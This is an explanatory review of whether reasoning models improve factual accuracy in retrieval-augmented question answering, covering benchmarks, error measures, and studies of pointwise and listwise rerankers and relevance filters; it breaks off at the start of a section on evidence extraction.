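# Using reasoning models to filter evidence and check answers: does longer deliberation improve factual accuracy?

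## What the pipeline does and how its errors are counted

A reasoning model is a language model that writes a long chain of intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. Some question-answering systems use such a model between the document search and the final response to discard weak passages, extract evidence, check a draft answer and determine whether the system should answer at all. Experiments have produced mixed results on whether the extra deliberation makes answers more accurate, and at which of these steps.

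An ordinary language model learns from a huge body of text to predict the next word. Training stores many facts in its numerical parameters, so it can answer closed-book questions, which are asked without documents or search. But this knowledge is incomplete and includes nothing newer than the training data. When a fact is missing, the model often gives a fluent wrong answer, which most of the literature calls a hallucination.

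The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches documents for the question and has the model answer from them. The term comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), which combined the model's "parametric" memory with a "non-parametric" one, a document collection that operators can replace as the world changes. *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Cheng, Luo and colleagues, 2025) traces the approach to Facebook, with a similar Google system, REALM, from about the same time. It divides the work after retrieval into "denoising", which removes irrelevant or contradictory material, and "reasoning" over what remains. In principle, a reasoning model could help with both.

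Reasoning in text began as a prompting technique. According to *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (Wang, Wang and Nie, 2025), telling large models to think step by step got them to write out intermediate steps, and their results improved markedly on complex arithmetic and symbolic problems but very little on simpler tasks. Developers later trained models to reason this way. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes one way to do this. The model is first trained on thousands of examples of conversational thinking, then with reinforcement learning, which adjusts it towards outputs that score well. Next come supervised training on reasoning and other data, and more reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness. Many reasoning models have a reasoning-effort setting that controls how long the model reasons, either as a level or as a budget of tokens (the word fragments that models read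 and write).

### One question through the pipeline

A multi-hop question is one whose answer requires two or more facts. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) gives an example about a member of the band Mother Love Bone who died shortly before the album "Apple" came out: which band had he been in earlier? One Wikipedia paragraph, about Mother Love Bone, identifies him as the frontman, Andrew Wood. Another, about the album "Return to Olympus", lists Wood as the lead singer of Malfunkshun, which is the answer.

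| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Error it should catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | The question, or a query built from it | A ranked list of passages | A fact missing from the model's memory, or out of date there |
| Discard passages | The question and each passage | A shorter list | Off-topic passages that mislead the model |
| Extract evidence | The question and the remaining passages | A few sentences or notes | Distracting detail inside a good passage |
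| Draft an answer | The question and the evidence | A candidate answer | Facts found but left uncombined |
| Check the draft | The draft and the evidence | Acceptance or rejection | A claim without support, or an answer to a different question |
| Answer, search again or abstain | The verdict and the remaining search budget | An answer, a new query or "I don't know" | A confident answer where the evidence is lacking |

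Retrieval is already difficult because neither Wood nor Malfunkshun appears in the question. A keyword search may still find the album's paragraph, which mentions Mother Love Bone in passing. Otherwise the system has to find Wood's name in the first paragraph and search again. In one version of their test, Yang and colleagues remove this difficulty by shuffling the two necessary paragraphs among eight others fetched by a keyword method, so the model only has to find the right two among the ten.

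Next, either a reranker (a model that reorders passages by relevance to the question) or a simple keep-or-drop filter shortens the list. This step can remove needed evidence. The paragraph about "Return to Olympus" contains the answer, but it looks marginal when judged alone because it concerns another band's record, so a strict filter would discard it. Extraction selects individual sentences rather than whole passages. Human annotators marked five of the eight sentences in the two paragraphs as necessary. One of the other three mentions Pearl Jam, a tempting wrong answer.

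The draft has to chain the facts, from band to singer to earlier band, and errors accumulate with each step. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) note in *MuSiQue* that if a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes k steps with probability at most p to the power k. At 90% per step, that is at most 81% for two steps and 66% for four.

A verifier, meaning any model or procedure that accepts or rejects a draft or an intermediate claim, now compares the draft with the evidence. It checks that Wood died just before "Apple" came out, that he sang for Malfunkshun, and that he did so before Mother Love Bone. The evidence supports all three claims. If the draft were Pearl Jam, the verifier should reject it, because nothing in the evidence puts Wood in that band. If the pipeline hadn't found the album's paragraph, it should run a new search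 for Wood's name, and abstain if that failed too.

### From trained tokens to reasoning traces

The first systems to make such judgements needed special training. *Self-RAG* (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2023) trained a single model to emit extra tokens while it wrote. These tokens record whether to retrieve, whether a passage is relevant, whether it supports the sentence just written (fully, partly or not at all), and how useful the response is on a scale of one to five. GPT-4 supplied between 4,000 and 20,000 example judgements of each type. A smaller critic model learned from these examples and inserted tokens into a training set of 150,000 instructions and responses. The final model learned from that set to produce text and judgements together.

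At answer time, the model writes one candidate sentence per passage, in parallel. Each candidate's score is its own probability plus a weighted sum of the probabilities of the best verdicts on relevance, support and usefulness. The default weights are 1.0 for relevance, 1.0 for support and 0.5 for usefulness, and operators can change them without retraining the model. Giving support more weight made citations more precise but the prose less fluent.

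On PopQA, a set of questions about obscure entities, the 7-billion-parameter version reached 54.9% accuracy, against 38.2% for the underlying Llama 2 model with retrieval. Llama 2 trained on the same instructions and responses, but without the tokens or the retrieved passages, reached 48.7% with retrieval at test time, so ordinary fine-tuning accounts for more than half of the gain.

*Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Yan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) leaves the answering model unchanged and adds a separate grader before it. The grader, a small model with 0.77 billion parameters, scores each passage for relevance to the question. If at least one passage scores above an upper threshold, the system keeps the retrieved material, cuts it into strips of a few sentences and drops the low-scoring strips. If every passage scores below a lower threshold, the system discards them all and searches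 the web. If neither condition holds, it combines the retrieved material with web results.

With a Llama 2 model this raised accuracy on PopQA from 50.5% to 54.9%. Adding web results to plain RAG for every question gave only 52.2%, so extra documents do not explain the whole gain. Without the trimming into strips, accuracy fell to 49.8%, slightly below plain RAG.

Yan and colleagues also asked ChatGPT to do the grading. It judged the quality of the retrieved passages correctly in 58.0% of cases with a plain prompt, 62.4% with step-by-step reasoning and 64.7% with a few worked examples, compared with 84.3% for the small trained grader. Prompting the ChatGPT of that time to reason therefore worked much less well than training a model for the task.

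However, the trained grader's skill was narrow. Yalavarthi (2026), in *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, rebuilt the system with a different answering model, Phi-3-mini, and got a similar improvement on PopQA in a single run, from 51.4% to 54.4%. An analysis of nine cases suggested that the grader mostly matches names and makes little use of meaning. On 40 questions about people's religion, it usually approved the retrieved passages, but the system answered only 5% of the questions correctly, probably because the passages were on topic but didn't contain the answer. On science exam questions, the grader returned the in-between verdict 88.3% of the time.

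A reasoning model might do better, because it can read a passage and work out whether the answer is in it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still presents both older designs side by side, but a general reasoning model can make the same judgements in its trace, without special tokens or a separate grader. This pattern resembles ReAct, an earlier prompting scheme in which a model alternates between reasoning, acting (by querying Wikipedia, for instance) and reading the results. The search agents that Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested in *BrowseComp-Plus* work this way. Each model had a search tool and chose its own queries and when to stop; GPT-5 averaged more than 20 searches per question.

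### Correctness, faithfulness and the error measures

An answer is correct if it agrees with the facts, and faithful if the supplied documents support it, whether or not it is true. If the Wikipedia paragraph named the wrong band for Wood, an answer that repeated it would be faithful but false. A model can also produce the correct answer, Malfunkshun, from its training when the documents don't name the band. A verifier that compares a draft only with the retrieved passages tests faithfulness, so it helps ensure correctness only to the extent that the passages are accurate.

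*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the SimpleQA benchmark, and many researchers follow its method for grading correctness. A grading model compares each response with a reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. A response that contradicts the reference counts as incorrect even if it is hedged. Several measures can be calculated from these three counts, and one can rise while another falls.

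In a hypothetical set of 100 questions, a model using little reasoning gets 60 right and 25 wrong, and leaves 15 unanswered. With more reasoning, it gets 62 right and 33 wrong, and leaves 5 unanswered.

| Measure | Calculation | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct ÷ all questions | 60% | 62% |
| Wrong-answer rate | Wrong ÷ all questions | 25% | 33% |
| Abstention rate | Unanswered ÷ all questions | 15% | 5% |
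| Guess rate | Wrong ÷ (wrong + unanswered) | 62.5% | 86.8% |
| Correct given attempted | Correct ÷ (correct + wrong) | 70.6% | 65.3% |

By accuracy alone, this is an improvement of two points, but the model has replaced ten abstentions with two more correct answers and eight more wrong ones. Whether that is better overall depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Wei and colleagues suggest a score that gives one point for a correct answer, zero for an abstention and minus p for a wrong answer. Here the total score changes by 2 − 8p, so the extra reasoning improves it only if p is less than 1/4. A penalty that low may be acceptable for a quiz, but not for a pharmacy.

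Similar names are used for different measures. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, call the wrong-answer rate the "hallucination ratio". The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses "hallucination rate" for the guess rate. After the extra reasoning, the model in the example would score 33% by the first definition and 87% by the second.

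The guess rate is also easy to misread because its denominator shrinks as a model answers more questions correctly. A model with 90 correct answers, 9 wrong and 1 unanswered has a guess rate of 90%, although it gets only 9% of the questions wrong. The guess rate should therefore be read alongside accuracy. In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the firm's knowledge test, Grok 4 and GPT-5 at high effort both had 39% accuracy, but their guess rates were 64% and 81%, which means they answered about 39% and 49% of all questions wrongly. Claude 4.5 Haiku had only 16% accuracy, but its guess rate of 26% implies wrong answers on only about 22% of the questions.

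Reasoning does not always make a model more likely to guess. On SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues recorded 38.2% correct, 60.8% incorrect and 1.0% not attempted for GPT-4o, which does not write a reasoning trace. The early reasoning model o1-preview did better on every measure in the table, with 42.7% correct, 48.1% incorrect and 9.2% not attempted. But the two models were trained separately, so the difference cannot be attributed to reasoning alone. Zhao and colleagues varied the length of reasoning within the same models and more often saw longer reasoning raise the number of attempts.

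Four benchmarks recur in this research:

- SimpleQA tests closed-book recall of single, checkable facts, with 4,326 questions.
- HotpotQA tests the combination of facts from different Wikipedia paragraphs, with about 113,000 questions.
- MuSiQue tests chains of two to four facts in which each step needs the one before, with about 25,000 questions and a set of unanswerable counterparts.
- BrowseComp-Plus tests persistent search for obscure answers in a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, with 830 questions.

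All of these benchmarks have flaws. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's items are faulty, and Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, have since cut it to 1,000 questions with better labels and fewer duplicates. HotpotQA has questions that models can answer by shortcut. Trivedi and colleagues give an example that seems to require identifying the author of a given book, but only one person in the supplied text is known for a satirical novel, so a model can skip that step. The Mother Love Bone question has a similar flaw, because the album's paragraph alone mentions a dead singer, his earlier band and his later membership of Mother Love Bone. High scores on HotpotQA are therefore weak evidence that a model has combined facts, which is largely why MuSiQue exists.

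### Reasoning on, reasoning longer, and new evidence

Claims about whether reasoning helps often conflate three questions: whether the model reasons at all, how long it reasons, and whether it can get new evidence while reasoning.

Zhao and colleagues gave 14 reasoning models closed-book questions and lengthened their reasoning traces through effort settings, token budgets, or appending the word "Wait" when a model was about to stop. For most of the models, accuracy did not rise consistently as the traces grew longer. They note that switching reasoning on can still beat leaving it off, but the gains from additional reasoning level off. Reasoning may therefore be useful even when accuracy stays flat from low to high effort, though a gain from switching it on does not justify using the highest setting.

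Whether fixing an error requires new evidence depends on the kind of error. An error is information-limited if the needed fact is absent from both the model's memory and its documents. It is compute-limited if the fact is available but the model has not made full use of it. Zhao and colleagues argue that longer reasoning by a fixed model, with no outside source, cannot add information about the correct answer beyond what the model already contains. Their argument doesn't establish how far below this limit a given model performs, so longer reasoning may still help with compute-limited errors.

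Chen and colleagues' results on BrowseComp-Plus show how large the information-limited share of errors can be. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, answered 14.58% of the questions correctly with a keyword search tool and 93.49% when it was given all the evidence documents directly. Missing documents don't explain the whole gap, because the model also didn't have to filter in the second condition. But its searches had found only 16.42% of the evidence, which suggests that missing documents were the main problem. Human annotators confirmed that the full set of documents was sufficient to answer the questions, so the 6.51% that GPT-4.1 still got wrong were compute-limited errors.

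When a model can search, the effect of more reasoning effort is hard to separate from the effect of more evidence. For the open model gpt-oss-20b, paired with a stronger retriever, raising effort from low to high increased accuracy from 13.37% to 34.58%. It also increased the number of searches per question from about 2 to about 24, and the share of the evidence found from 17% to 49%. Some of the 21-point gain may come from better use of each document, but much of it could come from having more documents. Separating the two effects requires holding the documents fixed and varying only the effort.

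## Judging which passages are relevant

Reranking experiments give every method the same retrieved passages, usually 100 per question, and compare only how each method orders them. They therefore measure the effect of a reasoning trace more directly than tests of search agents do. The trace usually makes the order worse when a fine-tuned model scores passages one at a time. When the model compares passages with each other, results conflict and most differences are small.

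Pointwise reranking scores each passage separately, which is easy to do in parallel, and then sorts the passages by score. Listwise reranking gives the model many passages at once and has it write out an order, such as "3 > 1 > 2". This is attractive for multi-hop questions because the model can connect passages it reads together. For example, it can link the paragraph about "Return to Olympus" to the one about Mother Love Bone through Andrew Wood.

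### Scores and rankings

The usual pointwise reranker is a language model fine-tuned to write "true" if passage p is relevant to question q and "false" if it is not. Before writing a token, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a number called a logit. If t is the logit for "true" and f the logit for "false", the relevance score is a softmax over the two:

R(q, p) = exp t(q, p) / [exp t(q, p) + exp f(q, p)]

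A reasoning reranker first writes a trace r about the passage. The formula stays the same, but both logits now depend on the trace as well:

R(q, p, r) = exp t(q, p, r) / [exp t(q, p, r) + exp f(q, p, r)]

Either way, the score depends only on the margin t − f. A margin of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a margin of 2 gives 0.88, and a margin of 7 gives 0.999.

Most researchers measure the quality of the resulting order with NDCG@10 (normalised discounted cumulative gain over the first ten positions). Each passage has a relevance grade, often from human assessors. The passage at position i contributes its grade divided by log₂(i + 1), so it counts in full at position 1, 63% at position 2, 50% at position 3 and 29% at position 10. Dividing the total by that of the best possible order gives a number between 0 and 1, which most papers multiply by 100. Some versions replace the grade with 2^grade − 1.

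Suppose someone searches for how to help a jammed finger and the search returns four passages. The grades and scores in this example are invented.

| Passage | Grade | Score without a trace | Score after a trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment, step by step | 3 | 0.95 | 0.9990 |
| Icing sore fingers | 2 | 0.60 | 0.9991 |
| Jammed and broken fingers compared | 1 | 0.35 | 0.9993 |
| Fixing a jammed printer | 0 | 0.02 | 0.0010 |

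The scores given without a reasoning trace put the passages in the ideal order, for an NDCG@10 of 1. The scores given after a trace reverse the order of the three finger passages, which lowers NDCG@10 to 0.79 (a discounted cumulative gain of 1 + 2/1.585 + 3/2 = 3.76, against an ideal of 4.76). But with a score cutoff of 0.5, and every grade above 0 counted as relevant, the reasoning reranker classifies all four passages correctly, while the direct one classifies only three correctly.

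NDCG depends only on the order of the passages, so high scores reduce it only when the tiny differences between them, such as 0.9990 versus 0.9993, no longer follow the degree of relevance.

### Reasoning about one passage at a time

Jedidi, Chuang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking*, trained pairs of pointwise rerankers on about 386,000 question–passage pairs from the web-search collection MS MARCO. Each example had a true-or-false label and a reasoning trace written by DeepSeek-R1. The two rerankers in a pair differed only in that one learned to write the trace and then the label, while the other learned to write the label alone. The base models were Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

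Jedidi and colleagues ran their tests on five web-search sets built on MS MARCO (DL19 to DL23) and on BRIGHT, a benchmark of 12 datasets from fields such as biology, coding and mathematics, where matching a question to a passage takes some inference. In a third condition, they turned off reasoning in the trained reasoning reranker by filling in its trace with one sentence saying the thinking was finished, so that it had to answer immediately.

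| Qwen2.5 size | Method | NDCG@10, MS MARCO | NDCG@10, BRIGHT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Direct | 61.3 | 19.0 |
| 1.5B | Reasoning | 55.9 | 15.6 |
| 1.5B | Reasoning switched off | 56.7 | 11.6 |
| 3B | Direct | 61.5 | 24.6 |
| 3B | Reasoning | 57.8 | 23.6 |
| 3B | Reasoning switched off | 58.3 | 23.4 |
| 7B | Direct | 62.4 | 31.0 |
| 7B | Reasoning | 57.4 | 27.8 |
| 7B | Reasoning switched off | 58.8 | 30.8 |

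Direct scoring had the best average at every size. At 7B, switching reasoning off closed nearly the whole gap on BRIGHT, even though the model had been trained to reason. Smaller models did benefit from reasoning on these harder questions. At 1.5B, switching it off lowered the score by 4 points. On competition mathematics, one of the 12 datasets, reasoning beat direct scoring at all three sizes.

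The list given to the rerankers already scored 27.0 on BRIGHT, which makes their averages look even weaker. The 7B reasoning reranker raised that score by less than a point, while the 7B direct reranker raised it by 4 points. All the smaller rerankers lowered the score.

Jedidi and colleagues then treated the 7B rerankers as plain classifiers on the MS MARCO sets. They took a score above 0.5 as a prediction of "relevant", and counted a passage as actually relevant only if assessors had given it one of the top two grades. Precision is the share of accepted passages that are relevant, recall is the share of relevant passages that the model accepts, and F1 combines the two. The table gives simple averages over the five sets, with the spread of scores on DL19 in the last column.

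| Method (7B) | Precision | Recall | F1 | NDCG@10 | DL19 scores between 0.1 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 54.2 | 76.7 | 63.2 | 62.4 | 11.4% |
| Reasoning | 49.3 | 77.8 | 60.1 | 57.4 | almost none |
| Reasoning switched off | 45.5 | 83.0 | 58.4 | 58.8 | 21.4% |
| Reasoning, mean of eight traces | 49.5 | 80.4 | 61.0 | 59.2 | 20% |

The reasoning reranker ranks passages less well than direct scoring partly because it classifies them less well, with lower precision and F1. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same model with reasoning switched off classified even less well and still ranked better. Switching reasoning off gave the model a middle range of scores. With reasoning on, it scored hardly any DL19 passages between the extremes and put 29.0% above 0.9, compared with 19.7% for direct scoring.

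One of their examples shows how this happens. For the query "how to help a jammed finger", the search returned a passage comparing jammed and broken fingers, which mentions in passing that a splint may treat both. The direct reranker scored it 0.374. The reasoning reranker scored it 0.999, after generating a trace that described the passage as "somewhat relevant", noted that it only had to be relevant, not complete, and ended with "Therefore, the answer is true." The reranker had already written its verdict when the score was computed, so the softmax measured little more than whether the next word would agree with it.

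The model's overall probability of writing "true" is the average of R(q, p, r) over all the traces it might write. A single trace gives only one of those scores, usually close to 0 or 1. The model's uncertainty is then in which trace it happens to write, so a ranking based on one trace can't use it. Averaging the scores from eight traces recovers some of that uncertainty. For the jammed finger, the average was 0.877, about what seven "true" verdicts and one "false" would produce. Averaging raised NDCG@10 to 59.2 on MS MARCO and 30.7 on BRIGHT, but both results were still below direct scoring and took eight times the compute of one trace.

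In *Rethinking Reasoning in Document Ranking*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with a newer model family, Qwen3, and found larger gaps. Direct scoring led by 9.0 points on BRIGHT at 4B and by 6.1 at 8B. On BEIR, a collection of standard search tasks, it led by 5.3 and 4.3 points. They also measured calibration. In a well-calibrated model, about 90% of the passages that score 0.9 are relevant. At 8B, the average gap between score and actual frequency was 0.105 for direct scoring and 0.151 with reasoning.

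### Attempts to repair pointwise reasoning

These results left open whether larger models or better training would close the gap. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, fine-tuned seven Qwen models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and tested them on DL19, DL20 and BRIGHT. Direct scoring beat reasoning in 20 of the 21 comparisons. The exception was Qwen2.5-14B on BRIGHT, where reasoning led by half a point. With Qwen3-32B, direct scoring led 73.7 to 70.1 on DL19 and 24.6 to 23.0 on BRIGHT. Llama-3.1-8B, from a different family, showed the same pattern.

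Better reasoning traces did not help much either. Human annotators preferred Gemini 3 Pro's traces to DeepSeek-R1's in 70% of 200 sampled cases, but rerankers trained on the Gemini traces ranked better in only 7 of 21 comparisons. Reasoning did help some models with little or no ranking training. Without fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B scored 15.3 on BRIGHT with a trace and 11.1 without one, but a trace lowered Qwen3-32B's DL19 score from 67.7 to 58.5.

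Chen and colleagues then tried three repairs on Qwen3 models of 0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters, each aimed at one suspected cause.

- Against poor classification, they used reinforcement learning, with 80% of the reward for a correct verdict and the rest for correct format. Classification accuracy matched or exceeded that of direct scoring in eight of nine tests. NDCG@10 was still behind in all nine, by 0.3 to 3.7 points.
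- Against extreme scores, they trained the models to give a grade from 0 to 4 as well as a verdict, and averaged the two into one score. This lifted most of the reasoning rerankers' scores, but it also lifted direct scoring. On DL19 and DL20, reasoning with grades trailed direct scoring with grades by 2.0 to 11.3 points.
- Against interference between writing and scoring, they split the work between two models. One wrote the trace, and the other read it along with the question and passage and gave only the score. Direct scoring without any trace kept a lead of 0.4 to 7.9 points.

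Classification can recover while ranking does not because a verdict depends only on the sign of the margin t − f. Rewarding correct verdicts pushes the margin to the right side of zero, but the reward is the same whether the margin ends up at 1 or at 7. The model therefore gets no training signal to give an excellent passage a larger margin than a passable one, which ranking requires. Direct scoring also learns only from true-or-false labels, but its margins remain informative because the model is less certain about borderline passages and has not yet written a conclusion that removes this uncertainty.

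As a more direct test, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to write its label twice in identical wording, once before the trace and once after it. Ranking by the logits of the second label instead of the first lowered NDCG@10 from 72.7 to 68.2 on DL19, from 69.2 to 66.0 on DL20, and from 22.0 to 19.5 on BRIGHT. They attribute the drop to the trace between the labels. Copying may also have contributed, because the first label was in the model's context when it wrote the second, and copying it would also push the logits to extremes.

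Their broader explanation is that a model's hidden numerical state can represent small differences in relevance, and that some of these are lost when the model has to put its judgement into words. They present this as a heuristic. It is not a strict limit, because a model that has written a trace can still attend to the question and the passage when it produces the score. They also did not test several remedies that look promising, such as training on a ranking objective or reading a continuous score from the model's internal state. There is strong evidence that current pointwise methods rank worse with a trace, but weaker evidence that this is unavoidable.

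### Reasoning about passages together

A listwise model can write that one passage answers the question more fully than another and rank them in that order. The loss of intermediate scores should therefore matter less, because the model does not have to express relevance as a single probability.

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonRank*, built a listwise reranker of this kind from Qwen2.5 models. Such a model often can't handle 100 passages at once, so the reranker uses a sliding window. It orders the last 20 passages, moves up by 10, orders the 20 passages there, and repeats this until it reaches the top of the list. This takes nine reasoning traces instead of the 100 that a pointwise reasoning model would write, and it made the 7B version 2 to 2.7 times as fast as a pointwise reasoning reranker of the same size.

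Ranking passages in windows complicates training because an ordering with a higher NDCG@10 can carry fewer relevant passages into the next window. Two relevant passages at positions 1 and 11 give a score of 0.61, but only the first is carried forward. Placing them at positions 9 and 10 carries both forward, yet lowers the score to 0.36. Liu and colleagues therefore also rewarded the model for getting relevant passages into the top ten in any order, and for producing a ranking similar to a reference ranking.

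On BRIGHT, ReasonRank raised the score of the list it was given from 30.6 to 35.7 with the 7B model and 38.0 with the 32B model. On R2MED, a set of medical search tasks, the score rose from 23.8 to 39.5 and 42.9. Much of this large improvement came from the training data, which consisted of 13,000 examples from science forums, coding, mathematics and web search. When Liu and colleagues trained the 7B model only on the web-search examples, it scored 30.1 on BRIGHT, slightly below the original list's 30.6.

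In *Rank-R1*, Zhuang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a model 20 passages, had it reason about which was most relevant, and repeated this within a sorting procedure until the top of the list was complete, a method called setwise reranking. They trained the model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it only for picking the right passage in the right format. On ordinary web searches, it beat a version fine-tuned without reasoning only at the 7B size, and by less than a point. On BRIGHT, it was clearly ahead at 14B.

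The critique by Lu and colleagues also covers listwise reranking. It is a fair test of ReasonRank because they used the same training data and reward. They trained Qwen3 models with and without reasoning traces, and the models without traces ranked passages slightly better every time. The table shows the BRIGHT results side by side. Only the differences within each study can be compared across studies, because the studies started from different lists of passages.

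| Study and model | Training | NDCG@10 with reasoning | NDCG@10 without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 7B | Fine-tuning | 33.2 | 33.0 | +0.2 |
| Liu and colleagues, 7B | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement | 35.7 | 33.6 | +2.1 |
| Lu and colleagues, 4B | Fine-tuning | 22.4 | 24.1 | −1.7 |
| Lu and colleagues, 4B | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement | 25.0 | 25.9 | −0.9 |
| Lu and colleagues, 8B | Fine-tuning | 24.5 | 24.9 | −0.4 |
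| Lu and colleagues, 8B | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement | 25.9 | 27.1 | −1.2 |
| Zhuang and colleagues, 3B | Reinforcement with reasoning, fine-tuning without | 10.8 | 10.1 | +0.7 |
| Zhuang and colleagues, 7B | Reinforcement with reasoning, fine-tuning without | 16.4 | 16.7 | −0.3 |
| Zhuang and colleagues, 14B | Reinforcement with reasoning, fine-tuning without | 20.5 | 16.7 | +3.8 |

The largest difference in favour of reasoning is also the hardest to interpret, because Zhuang and colleagues compared a model that had both reasoning and reinforcement learning with one that had neither. Ordinary fine-tuning had also lowered the 14B model's score from 18.0 to 16.7. Adding a reasoning prompt to the untrained model gave 19.3, so the reasoning trace itself may be worth 1 or 2 points here.

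ReasonRank and its critics still reach conflicting results, although both applied the same type of training to their reasoning and direct versions. In ReasonRank, reasoning has an advantage only after reinforcement learning. Lu and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, but found that reasoning did slightly worse. Weaker candidate lists do not explain this, because direct ranking at 8B still led by 35.3 to 33.9 when Lu and colleagues ran the first search with questions rewritten by GPT-4. The base models differ, which may matter. The advantage in one study and the deficit in the other may also be too small to mean much. When Chen and colleagues trained one direct pointwise reranker three times, its scores had a standard deviation of 0.7 points on BRIGHT and 1.7 on DL19.

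Lu and colleagues found that reasoning did improve the fit to their training data. After reinforcement learning, the 8B model averaged 87.6 with reasoning traces and 86.9 without them on a sample of training questions. On new web searches, it did slightly worse with traces. This suggests that the traces help a model reproduce the rankings it was taught more than they help it judge unfamiliar passages.

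Long traces do not seem necessary. Reinforcement learning cut the average trace in that experiment from 398 to 172 tokens while the ranking improved. In *Stop Overthinking*, Liu (2026) trained a listwise reranker on concise traces, and it was as effective as its teacher with 34% to 37% fewer tokens. These results don't show whether a system should use the saved tokens for further searches.

All these controlled comparisons used open models of at most 32 billion parameters. *Re$^3$Rank* (2026) includes a reference test of two much newer closed models, GPT-6.1-sol and GPT-6-luna. Each read all 50 candidates in a single call and named the ten most useful. But both ran only at their default reasoning effort, so the test cannot isolate the effect of reasoning on frontier models.

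### Filters that only keep or drop passages

Many pipelines do not need to rank passages. They pass on every passage the filter accepts, and the order hardly matters if the answering model reads them all. The case against reasoning is weaker for these pipelines, because the filter only has to decide whether each passage is relevant, and reasoning sometimes improves those decisions.

In an example from Chen and colleagues, a user asks what percentage of disability claims succeed after a hearing, but the passage gives the approval rate for initial applications. Both DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 3 Pro wrote in their reasoning traces that the passage concerned a different stage of the process, and rejected it. The small grader in *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* probably failed on passages like this.

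Across many passages, though, reasoning also changes how readily a model judges a passage relevant. Lu and colleagues tested their pointwise rerankers on sets with twice as many irrelevant passages as relevant ones and recorded the judgments. The last column below applies the 8B models' rates to a more typical list of 10 relevant and 90 irrelevant passages.

| Test set | Filter | Relevant passages kept | Irrelevant passages dropped | Passages passed on from the typical list |
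|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | Direct | 25.5% | 94.2% | 2.6 relevant, 5.2 irrelevant |
| MS MARCO | Reasoning | 35.9% | 85.5% | 3.6 relevant, 13.1 irrelevant |
| BRIGHT biology | Direct | 31.1% | 100.0% | 3.1 relevant, 0 irrelevant |
| BRIGHT biology | Reasoning | 50.5% | 98.1% | 5.1 relevant, 1.7 irrelevant |

On biology questions, the reasoning filter is clearly preferable for most purposes. It keeps two more relevant passages and fewer than two additional irrelevant ones. On web searches, it keeps one more relevant passage but also eight more irrelevant ones, which is worthwhile only if irrelevant passages do little harm to the answering model's accuracy. Both filters lose most of the relevant passages. Their teacher, DeepSeek-R1, would too, as it kept only 40.8% of them on MS MARCO. Jedidi and colleagues recorded much higher recall, probably in part because they counted only the most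 relevant passages. Losing relevant passages is especially serious for multi-hop questions.

An operator can normally correct for a strict filter by lowering the cutoff from 0.5 to, say, 0.2. With direct scores, this recovers some borderline passages. With scores from a single reasoning trace, it changes almost nothing, because few passages score between 0.2 and 0.5. Raising the cutoff to get a cleaner selection fails for the same reason. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in other classification tasks, including safety detection. Reasoning improved average accuracy but was often poorly suited to applications with strict precision requirements.

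A sensible compromise might be to score every passage directly and reason only about the uncertain ones, though none of these experiments tested this. On DL19, about 11% of the direct reranker's scores fell between 0.1 and 0.9, so a list of 100 passages would need about 11 reasoning traces. But if the system just keeps the top five or ten passages, it is ranking them, and direct scoring is the better choice for a pointwise model.

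### Relevance and reliability

Even a perfect relevance filter would accept a page that answers the question wrongly. *Careful Queries, Credible Results* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a search for California's minimum wage. A plain query finds a 2021 article that is entirely relevant but out of date, and gives $14 an hour. A query with a date restriction finds a 2025 government page that gives $16.

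WebFilter, a system built by Dai and colleagues, narrows its searches before any passage reaches the filter. It is a Qwen2.5-7B model that reasons, searches the web and answers. Dai and colleagues instructed it to use search operators such as "site:", which limits results to a particular website, and "after:", which limits them by date. With instructions alone, fewer than 10% of its queries contained an operator. They therefore added a small reward in training for using one, even when the answer was wrong. This raised the share to more than 75%.

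The small reward for using operators barely changed accuracy, which went from 59.9% to 60.1% on HotpotQA and from 65.8% to 65.2% on Bamboogle, a set of 125 multi-hop questions. Dai and colleagues then added a reward for operators that improved the search, as judged by a larger model. Accuracy rose to 65.2% on HotpotQA and 74.3% on Bamboogle, but on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, it ended half a point below its starting level.

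Restricting sources can also exclude the answer. WebFilter was asked which product, according to a commercial, cleaned a big carpet for less than half a crown. It first searched only Wikipedia and found nothing useful. After removing the restriction, it found the product, 1001, in a post that quoted the old advertisement. Trusted websites can also contain false statements, and the answering model still has to deal with misleading passages that get through. The benchmarks in these tests were ordinary question sets without planted falsehoods, so it is unclear from the gains how often WebFilter avoided a false page and how often it just found a more relevant one.

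## Extracting evidence from retrieved passages

A passage that passes the filter may contain only one relevant sentence, which the extraction step has to find. A model that reasons before extracting tends to keep more of the needed evidence. The effect of that reasoning on final accuracy is harder to judge, because most of these systems also have special training, and the answering model often receives something close to a finished answer.

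### Copying, summarising and reasoning first

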